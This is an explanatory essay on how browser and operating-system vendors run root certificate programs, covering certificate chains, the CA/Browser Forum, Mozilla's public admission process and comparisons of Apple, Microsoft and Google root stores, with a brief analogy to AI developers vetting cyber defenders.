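# Browser root certificate programs as a precedent for private gatekeeping of digital trust

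## How browser and operating-system vendors decide which certificates are trusted

A browser root certificate program is the staff, rules and procedures a software vendor uses to decide which organisations, called certificate authorities (CAs), may vouch for the identity of websites. A CA checks who controls a website and then signs a certificate, a digital statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that website's name. Most people rely on the programs of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. When a vendor adds a CA to its trusted list, every device that runs its software accepts that CA's certificates, though few owners know the list exists. If the vendor later removes the CA, the CA's customers have to get certificates elsewhere, or browsers will warn visitors away from their sites.

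Browser and operating-system vendors have decided which certificates to trust since 1995, though no legislature or treaty body assigned them this role. The practice bears on the broader question of what happens when private firms decide whom everyone else's software trusts. AI developers now make a comparable choice. OpenAI and Anthropic decide which people and organisations they accept as cyber defenders, meaning those who use cyber capabilities to protect systems, and so who gets models with fewer blocks on cybersecurity work.

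### A visit to a bank's website

When a customer opens her bank's website, the browser must set up an encrypted connection and confirm that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank before it sends her password. Public-key cryptography provides the encryption. The bank keeps a private key secret and gives a mathematically related public key to anyone who asks. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature came from the holder of the private key, but cannot feasibly work out the private key itself.

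The customer still needs to know whether the public key belongs to the bank. An impostor can make his own key pair, place himself between the customer and the bank, and present his public key as the bank's. The connection would still be encrypted, but the impostor could decrypt whatever the customer sent.

Certificates exist to prevent this. Before the visit, the bank asked a CA for one. How much the CA checked depends on the kind of certificate. For the most basic kind, a domain-validated certificate, the CA confirms only that the applicant controls the domain name. For organisation-validated and extended-validation certificates, it also verifies the organisation behind the name. Someone can control a domain without rightfully owning it, and *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, 2024) points out that the system will validate a fraudster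 who has taken over a domain.

When the customer connects, the following happens:

1. The bank's server sends its certificate together with an intermediate certificate, which belongs to the CA. The server also signs some data from this particular connection, which proves that it holds the private key matching its certificate.
2. The browser checks that the certificate names the site the customer asked for and has not expired.
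3. The browser takes the CA's public key from the intermediate certificate and uses it to check the signature on the bank's certificate.
4. The browser checks the signature on the intermediate certificate with the public key in the CA's root certificate.
5. The CA signed the root certificate itself, so no further signature remains to check. The browser looks for the root in its root store, the list of root certificates that it trusts by default. If the root is there, the page loads. If not, the customer gets a warning.

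CAs use intermediates for day-to-day signing so they can keep the root's private key offline in a physically secure place. Oakes and colleagues studied a panel of more than two million home users in 2017 and 2018 and found that 73% of valid chains had three steps and 22% had four (cited in Mueller, *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures*, 2026).

Checking signatures is arithmetic that gives the same answer on every computer, but the vendor's staff must judge which organisations' roots belong on the list. They make that judgement long before the customer types an address. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) gives the usual justification, which is that users can hardly know which of the many CAs deserve trust, so browser vendors decide for them.

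### Why one bad authority endangers every site

By default, the browser in this example accepts any root in the store, even if the bank never dealt with the CA that signed the certificate. Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton blog on technology policy, described this in 2010 as a "flat" model, in which every CA on the list has equal authority. Each can sign for any site in the world, even when another CA has already done so, and can pass the same power on to an organisation that users have never heard of.

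A bank can choose the most careful CA on the market and still be exposed to the least careful one in its customers' root stores. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021), which compares the root stores of the main operating systems and software libraries, starts from the premise that one compromised root is enough to impersonate nearly every site on the web. *User Profiles* (2025) explains that the attacker must also route the victim's traffic through his own server. This is a much greater obstacle for a petty thief than for a government or telephone company that runs the network.

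Some partial remedies exist. The certificate standard allows constraints that limit a CA to certain domain names, such as Chinese ones, but Freedom to Tinker found in 2010 that few products had implemented them. A site owner can also publish a CAA record, which names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for its domain, as Unmitigated Risk's *TOFU and the Web* recommended in 2022. But the CA has to check the record before it issues a certificate, so the record guards against an honest CA's mistake but not against a CA under an attacker's control. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, helps owners discover a bad certificate after a CA has issued it.

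Other designs would contain the damage better. In a web of trust, users accept keys vouched for by people they already know, which is little help to someone visiting a bank for the first time. In a hierarchy that follows the domain name system, each authority can sign only for names beneath its own, so the operator of .cn could not vouch for a bank under .com. Freedom to Tinker described this second design as promising because engineers were then about to deploy DNSSEC, a cryptographically signed version of the domain name system, at the root. DNSSEC has spread slowly, and the flat model remains in use, so it still matters which authorities are on the list. Mueller reports that in 2025 DNSSEC secured only 4.7% of some 209 million second-level domains.

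### Who can compel whom

Microsoft's list serves Windows, Apple's serves macOS and iOS, and Mozilla's serves Firefox. Google's serves Chrome, which mostly used the operating system's list until Google created its own root program in September 2022. Oracle keeps another list for the Java programming platform, though Ma and colleagues could not trace any of the 200 most common web clients in an April 2021 sample to it. Many other products, including most Linux distributions, use a derivative root store, which their makers copy from Mozilla's list and sometimes change.

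The lists differ a good deal. Across the historical versions that Ma and colleagues collected, Microsoft's list held an average of about 247 roots, Apple's 153 and Mozilla's 122. Grindal and colleagues think the vendors never merged their lists because each wants to assess the security risks of its own products for itself.

A root program can set conditions for a place on its list and remove a CA that breaks them, but it has no formal authority over how the CA runs its business, and it cannot stop users from leaving. A browser that blocks too many sites may drive users to a laxer one, so vendors have a reason to tighten standards together.

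The vendors coordinate in the CA/Browser Forum, which describes itself as a "voluntary gathering" of certificate issuers and suppliers of browsers and similar software. Comodo, then one of the larger CAs, initiated the first meeting in New York in 2005. A participant told Grindal and colleagues that the ostensible purpose was to "come up with a plan to kill DV Certs", the cheap domain-validated certificates with which GeoTrust and GoDaddy were undercutting the incumbents. Domain-validated certificates survived, and the group kept meeting. It produced rules for extended validation in 2007. In April 2011 it released for comment a draft of the Baseline Requirements, its minimum rules for issuing publicly trusted certificates. The breach of the Dutch CA DigiNotar that July made the work urgent, and the Forum finalised the requirements in November. It adopted written bylaws a year later.

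In 2023 the CA/Browser Forum had 55 voting CAs, 11 voting browser vendors and 7 associates without a vote. By November 2026 its *Members* page listed 13 entries on the browser side, two of them Mozilla's, with Opera, Brave and Cisco among the smaller names. Website owners and ordinary users have no vote, but Grindal and colleagues treat the CAs as proxies for website owners and the browser vendors as proxies for users. The claim is more convincing for browser vendors than for CAs, since a commercial CA also sells certificates to the website owners it is supposed to represent.

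The Forum can adopt rules by vote, but it cannot add a CA to any vendor's list or remove one. The Baseline Requirements cover how a CA must verify applicants and protect its keys, but not which CAs a root program should trust. They are enforceable because vendors can exclude a CA that ignores them. Outside auditors check compliance under either WebTrust, run by the Canadian accountancy body CPA Canada, or the European standard ETSI EN 319 411. According to AppViewX, which sells certificate-management software, the root programs receive the results and the CA must fix whatever problems the auditors find, often by revoking certificates. If an auditor refuses to issue a clean report, only a root program can decide to exclude the CA.

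### How the vendors came to hold the list

In the early 1990s most specialists expected governments to sit at the top of any such system. The International Telecommunication Union and two other international standards bodies had published X.509, the certificate format that browsers still use, in 1988. Its designers envisioned a global directory run by national telephone monopolies, with a national CA at the head of each country's section. In 1994 Santosh Chokhani, an American security expert, proposed a four-layer national system for the United States, with one policy authority at the top and authorities for sectors such as hospitals below it. He suggested that for traffic between countries, the national roots could certify one another or a United Nations agency could manage a root above them all.

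Utah wrote a version of this into law in March 1995, under which a state agency would act as root CA and license private CAs. Washington, Florida, California and Malaysia passed laws on the same model. Mueller, who reconstructs this history, stresses that governments were also interested in surveillance. In April 1993 the Clinton administration had proposed the Clipper Chip, a plan under which government agencies would hold copies of private keys. In May 1996 a draft White House paper tied the regulation of CAs to official access to decrypted messages. The campaign against the Clipper Chip made any government role in handling keys harder to defend.

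Meanwhile, Netscape, the leading browser company, wanted people to type credit card numbers into web pages, so in 1995 it built an encryption protocol called SSL into its browser. Online shops then needed certificates. VeriSign, a spin-off from the cryptography firm RSA Data Security, incorporated in April 1995 to sell them, and other firms followed within a year. These firms didn't need a statute because they could allocate liability through click-through contracts. The browser also needed a list of CAs to accept. By Mueller's account, Netscape Navigator 2, released in September 1995, came with preloaded roots, including those of AT&T, MCI Mail, CommerceNet and RSA. Browsers have relied on preloaded roots ever since.

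Shipping a list of trusted CAs was a product decision more than a bid for authority, and the early lists were poor. In 2002, the security researcher Peter Gutmann complained that many of the listed CAs were completely unknown, used weak keys or keys with 40-year lifetimes, or had gone out of business and left their keys to be sold.

Mueller concludes from this history that private trust hierarchies displaced sovereign ones and that browser vendors are the "true root authorities." A government can still run a CA, but only within a system it does not control. His best evidence comes from China, a state firmly committed to sovereignty over its part of the internet. Between September and December 2025, his team connected to .cn sites through a server in Beijing and found that foreign CAs, especially American ones, had issued a dominant share of the certificates.

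This is good evidence that states lost control of the top of the hierarchy, but weaker evidence for the "largely denationalized" order that Mueller also describes, because the firms that replaced states have home countries. All four root programs belong to American organisations, and companies headquartered in the United States supplied about 60% of participants in the CA/Browser Forum. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) notes that the American CA DigiCert largely left Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after which Russian sites depended heavily on two other foreign CAs. In 1995, American export controls already required Netscape to give foreign users a version with 40-bit keys, which an attacker could break in about two days.

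### How concentrated the system is

Mueller counts about 200 major certificate issuers under the four root programs. Browser use is far more concentrated, with the four vendors' browsers carrying about 97% of human web traffic in the third quarter of 2026. TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on data from the network company Cloudflare, puts Chrome at 68.6%, Safari at 17.8% and Microsoft's Edge at 6.9%. TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) puts Firefox at 3.7%.

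These shares are only a rough guide to each root program's power. Ma and colleagues reported in 2021 that Apple did not let other browsers apply their own root policies on iPhones, so Chrome users there depended on Apple's list. Mozilla's list is used by much more software than Firefox. They traced 34% of the most common web clients to it, compared with 23% to Apple's and 20% to Microsoft's. However, Chrome on Android made up much of Mozilla's portion, and Google has since given Chrome its own list.

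Among CAs, one non-profit dominates. Grindal and colleagues drew a random sample of one million web addresses in January 2023, obtained certificate data for 487,476 of them, and traced 61% of the certificates to Let's Encrypt, which issues domain-validated certificates automatically and free of charge. Newer counts agree on who leads and differ on the margin:

- W3Techs' *Market share yearly trends for SSL certificate authorities* gives Let's Encrypt 67.5% on 11 November 2026, GlobalSign 22.1% and Sectigo, the former Comodo, 4.6%.
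- TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026) counts new certificates instead. Of roughly 4.55 billion in the 28 days to 19 June 2026, Let's Encrypt issued 54.5% and Google 13.5%.

W3Techs shows Let's Encrypt's share rising from 9.2% to 63.3% during 2024, while that of another CA, IdenTrust, fell from 55.3% to 0.1%. IdenTrust had long vouched for Let's Encrypt's certificates with its own root, so the increase very probably reflects relabeling rather than a change in market share. CA rankings also differ between busy sites and the web as a whole. The Internet Society finds GlobalSign ahead among more popular sites, while an undated comparison by Unmitigated Risk ranks Google's CA first and Let's Encrypt third by actual Firefox use.

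In July 2022, Unmitigated Risk calculated that 2.15% of CAs issued 98.59% of certificates. By default, the rest could still issue trusted certificates for any domain. A vendor could remove most of these smaller CAs with little disruption, but removing one of the largest would break much of the web. The threat of removal is therefore weakest against the CAs that most sites depend on.

Google is the second-largest issuer by the June 2026 count, and it decides whether its competitors' certificates work in the browser that carries two-thirds of web traffic. This dual role complicates a common defence of browser vendors' control over which CAs are trusted. Grindal and colleagues argue that vendors have nothing to gain from excluding CAs arbitrarily because they "do not participate in the CA market", but Google does. It gives its certificates away, so it would earn little directly from shutting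 out a rival, but its conduct as a gatekeeper now needs checking in a way that a disinterested party's would not.

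## Mozilla's public process for admitting a certificate authority

In the Mozilla Root Store Policy, which governs the CAs that Firefox trusts, Mozilla commits to making admission decisions "through a public process" and charges applicants no fee. A CA files its documents publicly, outsiders can question it for six weeks, and Mozilla announces its intended decision a week before acting on it.

Mozilla also reserves the right to refuse any CA, and accepts "no obligation to explain the reasoning behind any inclusion decision". Outsiders can see the evidence and argue about it, but they do not vote on the decision.

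### From application to Firefox

A CA starts by assembling a set of documents, the central one being its certification practice statement (CPS), a public account of how it checks applicants, issues certificates and revokes them. It adds its audit reports, an auditor's account of how it created the root's private key, a self-assessment, less than a year old, of its compliance with the rules, and a statement of why its inclusion would benefit Mozilla's users.

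According to Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Overview*, the CA then opens a case in the CCADB, the Common CA Database that the root programs share, where it uploads its root certificate and requests inclusion. It also opens an entry in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker. Labels on the Bugzilla entry let anyone see whether the request is waiting for documents, under discussion or on hold.

Reviewers first check that the file is complete, the documents are public and the root passes basic technical tests. In a closer review, they compare the CPS with the self-assessment and the rules, examine the audits, and test whether the CA's servers correctly report which certificates it has revoked. Mozilla's *CA/Application Process* allows a member of another root program or a volunteer whom Mozilla has approved to do part of this work. The closer review can come before, during or after the public discussion.

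A root program opens the public discussion by posting the request to the CCADB Public mailing list. Under the CCADB rules, the discussion runs for six continuous weeks, and no more than three discussions may run at once. The CA must answer questions. At the end, the root program posts a summary that lists any objections the CA left unanswered. If problems remain, Mozilla can close the request, send it back for verification, or put it on hold until the CA rewrites a document or changes a procedure.

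If the request gets this far, Mozilla announces on its security-policy mailing list whether it intends to approve or reject it, then waits seven days for final objections. If Mozilla approves the request, a representative records the approval in Bugzilla, and the root goes into NSS, the cryptographic library that contains Firefox's list of trusted roots. Mozilla usually batches these changes about every three months. The CA confirms that its root works in a test version of Firefox, a second Mozilla representative reviews the code, and users receive the root in an ordinary browser update.

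### Where the time goes

Mozilla estimates that the process takes four to eight months if every document is correct and the CA passes every test and answers promptly. It allows one to three weeks for the completeness check, six to twelve for verification, six for discussion, and six to twelve for the decision and the Firefox release. These stages total 19 to 33 weeks, excluding the two to eight weeks it suggests for the CA's own preparation.

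Mozilla says that admitting a new certificate authority (CA) typically takes up to two years, and longer if the CA is slow to supply information. It also quotes an ideal of four to six months for applicants with its highest priority, P1, but *Prioritization of Root CA Inclusion Requests* (Wilson 2021) assigns P1 to CAs with a good record that are replacing a root already on the list.

The public discussion normally lasts six weeks, so it cannot account for much of the difference. The queue of pending requests suggests that more of it arises in the earlier stages. Wilson, who handles inclusion requests for Mozilla, reports on the queue at CA/Browser Forum meetings. Wilson's *Browser News* (2024) lists 23 pending requests in February 2024. Mozilla had at least 34 by October 2025 (Mozilla, 2025) and 29 on 11 March 2026, plus one it had just approved (Wilson, *March 2026 Mozilla News*, 2026).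 The backlog was larger in October 2020, when about 42 CAs were in the process (Mozilla, 2020).

The 29 requests of March 2026 stood as follows:

| Stage | Requests | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Initial status, with data missing | 10 | The CA |
| Information verification | 15 | Mozilla, the CA or both |
| Ready for discussion, or awaiting CPS review | 3 | Mozilla |
| In public discussion | 1 | The CA and the public |
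| Pending approval | 0 | Mozilla |

The division of responsibility mostly follows Mozilla's *CA/Dashboard*, which tracks the queue of applications. Twenty-five of the 29 were not yet ready for discussion. The rules allow three discussions at once, but only one was running, about a Cybertrust Japan root. The delay thus builds up while the CA and Mozilla's reviewers are still exchanging documents. *June 2025 Mozilla News* (Wilson, 2025) had already proposed speeding up these stages by tightening Mozilla's internal procedures and pressing CAs for missing information. The queue was shorter the following March than in October, but these totals can't show whether the reviewers had become faster or fewer CAs had applied.

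Newcomers may also have to wait behind a growing number of established CAs. In March 2026, 70 roots on Mozilla's list were still trusted for both websites and email. Mozilla now admits only single-purpose roots, and CAs have until the end of 2028 to give up one of the two uses on each of these older roots. Many will presumably apply for new roots for the other use. Both Mozilla and the CCADB rules give priority to requests that replace an existing root.

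### What the reviewers judge

Much of the file addresses the risk that someone other than the CA has a copy of the root's private key. Copying a key leaves no trace on the original, so Mozilla wants evidence about the key's entire history.

That evidence begins with the key generation ceremony, in which the CA creates the key pair in front of an auditor. Audits must then follow at least once a year, with no gaps between the periods they cover, even if the CA has not yet issued anything from the root. Mozilla counts a gap of a single day as a warning sign. The CA must also show that, since creating the key, it has always complied with the version of the rules then in force.

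Since 1 July 2026, Mozilla has accepted only roots whose key pair is at most five years old when the CA applies. This limit is one of the changes in version 3.1 of the policy, which Mozilla announced that June in *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026). Mozilla stops trusting a root for websites 15 years after the CA generated its key, so a root with an older key has less time left in use.

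The CPS matters because reviewers can hold the CA to it. A promise to act within 24 hours is easier to check than a promise to act "promptly". Version 3.1 requires CAs, by July 2027, to describe their practices in terms that are explicit, bounded and verifiable. It forbids words such as "promptly" and "periodically" wherever the CA could reasonably give a figure. CAs must also publish the document in a text format with a public version history.

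For each type of certificate it plans to issue, an applicant for website trust must also support at least one automated method of checking that the requester controls the domain and of delivering the certificate. It proves this by running public test sites and renewing their certificates at least every 30 days.

Besides addressing these risks, a new applicant must make a case for its value to Mozilla's users, with evidence on, for example, the markets it serves, the languages it works in, its readiness for automation and its reliability. Mozilla publishes no formula for weighing this value against the risk. The comparison puts small newcomers at a disadvantage, because admitting a CA with a few thousand customers in one country exposes all Firefox users to a risk for the benefit of a few. A large incumbent that wants to replace an old root can point to the millions of sites already using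 it.

Mozilla suggests that some applicants would do better to operate under a CA already on the list, using an intermediate certificate signed by that CA. The one approval in the March 2026 count, for the Japanese registry JPRS, was of this kind. A new outside organisation still needs Mozilla's approval before it can use an intermediate certificate that has no technical limits on the names it can sign for.

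### The published grounds for refusal

A CA can have complete documentation and still be a bad choice. In January 2023, after a dispute over TrustCor, a CA already on Mozilla's list, Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson circulated a set of warning signs about applicants' conduct. She hoped to make hard decisions "more deterministic" (*DRAFT: Root Inclusion Considerations*, 2023) and to let Mozilla reject some applicants before public discussion began.

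The current version, Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Considerations*, sorts problems with applicants into three levels. Mozilla should refuse a CA for "unacceptable behavior", which includes lying about a problem, deliberately breaking the rules, repeating errors it claimed to have fixed, and having close ties to a company that distributes spyware. Several instances of "concerning behavior" together may lead to refusal. Examples are a post-office box for an address, a shell company that hides who is in charge, and an audit team with no experience of CAs. An applicant that shows "warning signs", such as slow answers or gaps between audits, must improve or face refusal.

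Some of these grounds rest on facts that an outsider could check, but nearly all require judgement as well:

| Subject | What an outsider can check | What Mozilla has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Whether a day or more separates two audit periods | Whether the audit team was experienced enough |
| Ownership | Whether a shareholder has enough votes for legal control, with a floor of 10% | Whether the CA has been open about who controls it |
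| Government ties | Whether the country scores below 50 on internet freedom or on the Corruption Perceptions Index | Whether the ties amount to a "nexus", and whether the CA has shown that it guards against corruption |
| Surveillance | Public records of ownership and business partners | Whether a suspicion of close ties is "reasonable" |
| Past mis-issuance | The CA's public incident reports | Whether the CA found the root cause, and whether its errors are frequent |
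| Conduct during the application | The dates and text of its replies | Whether the replies were prompt, detailed and candid |

The thresholds constrain Mozilla less than they appear to. Mozilla hasn't specified how many concerns count as "several", and it may refuse a CA for reasons not on the list. One warning sign is a priority of P4 or P5, which Mozilla itself assigns. In the 2021 scheme, P4 describes an applicant whose responsiveness and compliance history are merely "average". Auditors cannot measure the factor at the top of that scheme, which is alignment with the Mozilla Manifesto, Mozilla's statement of its principles for the internet.

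One of the firmest rules is that Mozilla should refuse a CA, however well it is run, in a region where American export rules prevent the CA from using the CCADB, which runs on software from the American company Salesforce. The same rule applies to a CA that cannot sign a contract with an American company.

Kathleen Wilson's list has probably made refusals easier to predict, since applicants can read it beforehand and identify their own weak points. Even with the list, two reasonable reviewers could agree on every fact about a CA and still disagree about whether to admit it.

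### Who takes part

Anyone may join the mailing lists, and a good objection can have an effect. Kathleen Wilson's first draft named "network surveillance" as unacceptable without qualification. Kurt Seifried, a participant on the list, asked about security firms that monitor networks for the customers who own them, and she then narrowed the wording. The current version covers surveillance done without permission or in a way that endangers someone's privacy or the security of their devices. In March 2023, another participant in the *DRAFT* thread (2023) asked why a CA's refusal to serve someone should be a problem if it was legal. The published list does not include such refusals.

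The message that opens a public discussion used to contain the details of the case, copied by hand from the CCADB. In February 2026, Ben Wilson proposed replacing most of these details with a link to a live report (*Updates to the CCADB Root Inclusion Public Discussion Process*, 2026). Aaron Gable, writing from a Let's Encrypt address, asked whether someone curious about an old root in twenty years could still find out why it had been added. Wilson conceded the next morning that the live report would change, and agreed to attach a PDF copy to each opening message.

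In both exchanges, Mozilla's staff listened to a specific point and acted on it, but few people took part. Five days after Wilson's proposal, only Gable and one other outsider had replied. Mozilla describes help with reviewing applications and contributing to the discussions as its "most pressing need", which suggests that volunteers are scarce.

Staff at other CAs are the best equipped to help because they know where a CPS is likely to be weak. Mozilla requires CAs on its list to follow the discussions and encourages them to contribute. But they also have commercial reasons to obstruct a competitor, or to go easy on one that will someday review them. Ordinary Firefox users, who bear the risk of a bad decision, can also post, but they have little reason to read a CPS, which is a long technical document.

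Thin participation matters because the discussion may close, and the request can go forward to the last call, if no one raises a concern in six weeks. Silence might mean that several experts read the documents and found nothing wrong, or that nobody opened them. The record looks the same either way, and if nobody opened them, users depend entirely on the review by Mozilla or another root program.

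Mozilla will also soon be able to see audit evidence that the public can't. For audit periods beginning on or after 1 July 2027, every CA on its list for websites must obtain a detailed controls report, in which the auditor describes each test and its result. The CA must give Mozilla the report within 30 days of a request, and Mozilla will keep it confidential. Secrecy is reasonable because a full account of a CA's defences would help an attacker. The rule should improve Mozilla's supervision of CAs it has already admitted, but it will leave outside critics with less information than the people they are trying to check.

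### The final say, and what a refused applicant can do

The owner and peers of Mozilla's CA Certificate module, whom Mozilla has appointed to look after this part of the project, decide whether to admit a certificate authority. They don't count votes on the mailing list. Other root programs share the discussion, but each makes its own decision, by its own criteria and on its own timetable.

Anyone who objects to a decision, whether a refused CA or someone who thinks Mozilla should have kept a CA out, can appeal to Mozilla's Firefox Technical Leadership Module Committee, whose decision is final. The Mozilla Root Store Policy sets no deadline or standard for the committee's decisions. Mozilla need not give reasons, so an applicant might have to infer from the public discussion what to argue against. Review by different people in the same organisation may catch a mistake, but it offers little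 protection to a CA whose dispute is with Mozilla itself.

The CA may also reapply "with a fully compliant root". The work involved depends on what went wrong. If the CPS was vague, the CA can rewrite it. If the audits don't cover the key's whole life, the safest course is to generate a new key pair with an auditor present and build a new audit record. The new age limit adds some urgency. If a CA applies with a key that is three and a half years old and Mozilla refuses it two years later, the key is too old to submit again, even if the CA has corrected every other fault.

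In the meantime the CA can apply to Apple, Google and Microsoft, or look for a listed CA willing to vouch for it, an arrangement Mozilla must approve. Mozilla's licence also lets anyone who distributes software based on Firefox add the CA's root to their own version. People who use Firefox itself would still see a warning when visiting the websites of the CA's customers.

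## The root programs of Apple, Microsoft and Google

Apple, Microsoft and Google, like Mozilla, publish rules for admission and require independent audits. The programs differ mainly in how much outsiders can learn about a decision on a particular CA.

### How each company admits a CA

Microsoft's process is the most private. According to Microsoft's *New CA Application*, the applicant emails a form and joins a queue. Microsoft then reviews the applicant's documents, screens its managers and ultimate owners, checks for state ownership, and judges whether admitting it would benefit Microsoft's customers. An applicant that passes gets preliminary approval and a deadline for any remaining audits. It then signs a contract, and Microsoft adds its root to the Windows list. The published steps include no public discussion. Microsoft informs unsuccessful applicants by email and may refuse a CA "for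 any reason or no reason at all".

In March 2026, Microsoft was not accepting new CAs and gave no date for reopening. Some applicants had trouble finding the form. Nikolov asked where to find it on behalf of BORICA, a Bulgarian company on the European Union's own list of trusted providers, in *Apply for Microsoft Trusted Root Program*, an undated post on Microsoft's help forum.

Google's process is closer to Mozilla's. Under Google's *Apply for Inclusion* (2025), the CA files its documents in the CCADB, Chrome's staff check that the file is complete, and a public discussion follows. The staff then review the evidence in detail, including anything raised in the discussion, and tell the CA their decision. The CA must show that its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of including it. Google promises no timetable and is "not obligated to justify any inclusion decision".

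Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) adds technical conditions, including a five-year limit on the age of a root key and an automation requirement, both similar to Mozilla's. A CA with two roots in the store can add another only by removing one. If Google revises the policy while reviewing an application, the applicant must check the application against the new version and resubmit it. Google measures a CA's value mainly by how widely websites use its certificates, which favours incumbents, as Mozilla's test does.

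Apple has moved its policy and application instructions to GitHub, which keeps a public history of changes. In slides for the CA/Browser Forum, Apple (2026) said it makes final decisions by the end of January for software released around March, and by the end of June for software released around September. A CA that narrowly misses one deadline may therefore wait six months for the next. Apple looks favourably on applicants that intend to keep few roots and whose CPS measurably meets Apple's requirements.

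Apple also asks CAs to explain their value in writing. IdenTrust (2025) has published its answers, which describe how it detects and reports its own compliance failures. An earlier IdenTrust document covers how quickly it moves customers from an old root to a new one.

| | Mozilla | Apple | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a CA applies | Files in the CCADB and Bugzilla, then faces public discussion | Follows instructions on GitHub | Emails a form; closed to new CAs in March 2026 | Files in the CCADB, then faces public discussion |
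| What the program makes public | Policy, root list, applications, discussions, incident reports | Policy, root list | Policy, root list | Policy, root list, discussions, incident reports |
| Who decides | Owner and peers of the CA Certificate module | Apple | Microsoft | Chrome Root Program |
| Discretion and reasons | May refuse any CA without explaining | Not covered in its March 2026 slides | May refuse for any reason or none | Sole discretion, with no duty to explain |
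| Appeal | To a Firefox leadership committee | Not covered in its March 2026 slides | None in the published steps | None in the published steps |

Apple's slides are a five-page summary of its program, so their silence about appeals is no evidence that Apple refuses to hear them.

### Where "opaque" is a fair description

*Position Paper* (Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou, 2022) found Mozilla relatively transparent. Microsoft published detailed requirements but reserved the final decision for itself. Apple published the least, little more than a few brief criteria, though its move to GitHub has made the finding about Apple partly out of date.

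The reasons behind individual decisions are still opaque. In February 2014, after almost a year and a half without changes, Apple altered 67 roots in one update. Ma and colleagues could see which roots had changed but not why. They also could not tell whether Apple had held the changes for a single update or its public archive was missing earlier ones.

Outsiders can study the lists themselves. Ma and colleagues reconstructed their history from the source code Apple publishes and from outside archives of Microsoft's update files. Google also requires every CA on its list to report failures publicly in Bugzilla, however minor they seem, and bases its own evaluation on those reports. Anyone can therefore examine much of the evidence behind Google's decisions to punish CAs. Most large CAs are on several lists, so Apple and Microsoft users benefit from these reports too. Outsiders can learn least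 about a CA that only Microsoft trusts, since neither Mozilla nor Google can make it report anything.

Google consults the CAs on its list before it changes its rules. Google's *Moving Forward, Together* says it first proposed removing roots after seven years, then settled on 15 after hearing from those CAs and studying public data. Google gathers their comments largely through meetings, email and CCADB messages, so outsiders see much less of the negotiation than of the resulting rule. Google's *CABF F2F 64 Chrome Browser Update* (2025) described these channels as satisfactory.

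Mozilla can also refuse a CA without explanation, so a rejected CA has only slightly more protection there. Its openness mainly benefits everyone else, who can read the file and judge whether the refusal made sense.

### Why Google built its own list

While Chrome relied on the operating system's list, it could accept a certificate on one computer and reject it on another. Google's Ryan Sleevi explained the decision to end this arrangement in a December 2020 post to Mozilla's community (Sleevi, *Announcing the Chrome Root Program*, 2020). Google was replacing the operating systems' certificate-checking code with its own. A root program sometimes trusts a CA only in part, for example by accepting its old certificates and rejecting new ones. The checking code has to enforce such conditions, so Google wanted to control both the list and the code.

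Chrome's first list consisted mostly of roots that most of its platforms already trusted, which kept disruption low (Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy Archive*). Chrome began using the list in version 105, on every major platform except iPhones and iPads, where Apple's rules prevented this.

Much of Sleevi's post described how Google would work with Mozilla. He called Mozilla's program the "gold standard" and said that Google would keep discussing new CAs and incidents on Mozilla's mailing list, because a second list would divide a small community of experts. Google would also help review applicants' documents. But it would reach its own conclusions, which might differ from Mozilla's, and Chrome's leadership would settle any disputes. Sleevi had advised Mozilla on CAs since 2015 as a peer of its module. He gave up the title to avoid confusion about who decided what, but promised to keep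 doing the same work.

Kathleen Wilson, who ran Mozilla's program, welcomed Google's plan within an hour. Google intended to prioritize the requests that would most improve security, and Wilson thought Mozilla should perhaps do the same. Mozilla published its own priority scheme the following year.

This arrangement is good for users, since a reviewer who finds a flaw can protect people on both browsers. It is less obviously fair to the reviewers, because those who volunteered to help a non-profit now also supply evidence to Google, which does not have to give them a vote or an explanation.

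### How far the lists disagree

Ma and colleagues collected 619 snapshots of ten root stores, the oldest from 2000, and measured how much their contents overlapped. The stores fell into four families, descended from the lists of Mozilla, Apple, Microsoft and Java, and the families stayed distinct throughout the decade to 2021.

Microsoft was the most permissive, trusting 30 roots that no other program had ever accepted for websites, compared with 13 for Apple and one for Mozilla. Eleven of the 30 belonged to CAs that had tried to join Mozilla's list. Mozilla rejected seven, and four gave up after critical review. Many of the others were less worrying, including nine that Mozilla had recently admitted or was still considering.

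Microsoft was also slower to remove old roots. Its average snapshot contained about ten expired roots, compared with about one in Mozilla's. In July 2019, Mozilla removed Certinomis, a French CA that had, among other failings, used its own signature to restore trust in a CA that browsers had rejected. Microsoft still trusted Certinomis when the study's data ended, more than 600 days later.

Purushothaman and colleagues took a single snapshot of the lists in 2022. They also counted government roots by searching the certificates for words such as "National" and the names of governments, then checking the results by hand:

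| | Microsoft | Apple | Mozilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root certificates | 432 | 159 | 158 |
| Organisations behind them | 133 | 59 | 55 |
| Government roots | 61 | 11 | 9 |

Only 123 roots were on all three lists, and 69 of the organisations were on Microsoft's list alone. The lists differ less on which roots to trust for websites than these totals imply, because the totals include roots trusted only for other purposes, such as signing email or software. The government figures are probably too low because the search missed companies that a state partly owns, such as Deutsche Telekom.

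Forty-nine of the 61 government roots on Microsoft's list were on no other list in the study, including roots of Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. This is partly because Microsoft lets a government join without the standard commercial audit if it issues website certificates only for its own national domains. Microsoft writes this limit into its contract with the government, but Purushothaman and colleagues could not establish whether Windows also enforces it. The contract alone would not stop a government from signing a certificate for a foreign bank.

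They then examined certificates that websites actually used, with data from Censys, a company that scans the internet. Of about 585,000 trusted certificates, 26 worked only with Microsoft's list, one only with Apple's and none only with Mozilla's. So people who switch browsers will almost never notice that the lists differ.

Even a CA that issues almost no certificates can sign one for any website, so this near-agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Some of the organisations that only Microsoft trusts may serve government networks that an internet scan can't see, but a government could install its root on its own computers without asking every Windows user to trust it.

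### What goes wrong when others copy Mozilla's list

Every derivative root store that Ma and colleagues examined came from Mozilla's list. Copying saves a small software project the work of judging CAs, but the copies were often old. The researchers calculated how many significant updates each one was behind Mozilla, averaged over time:

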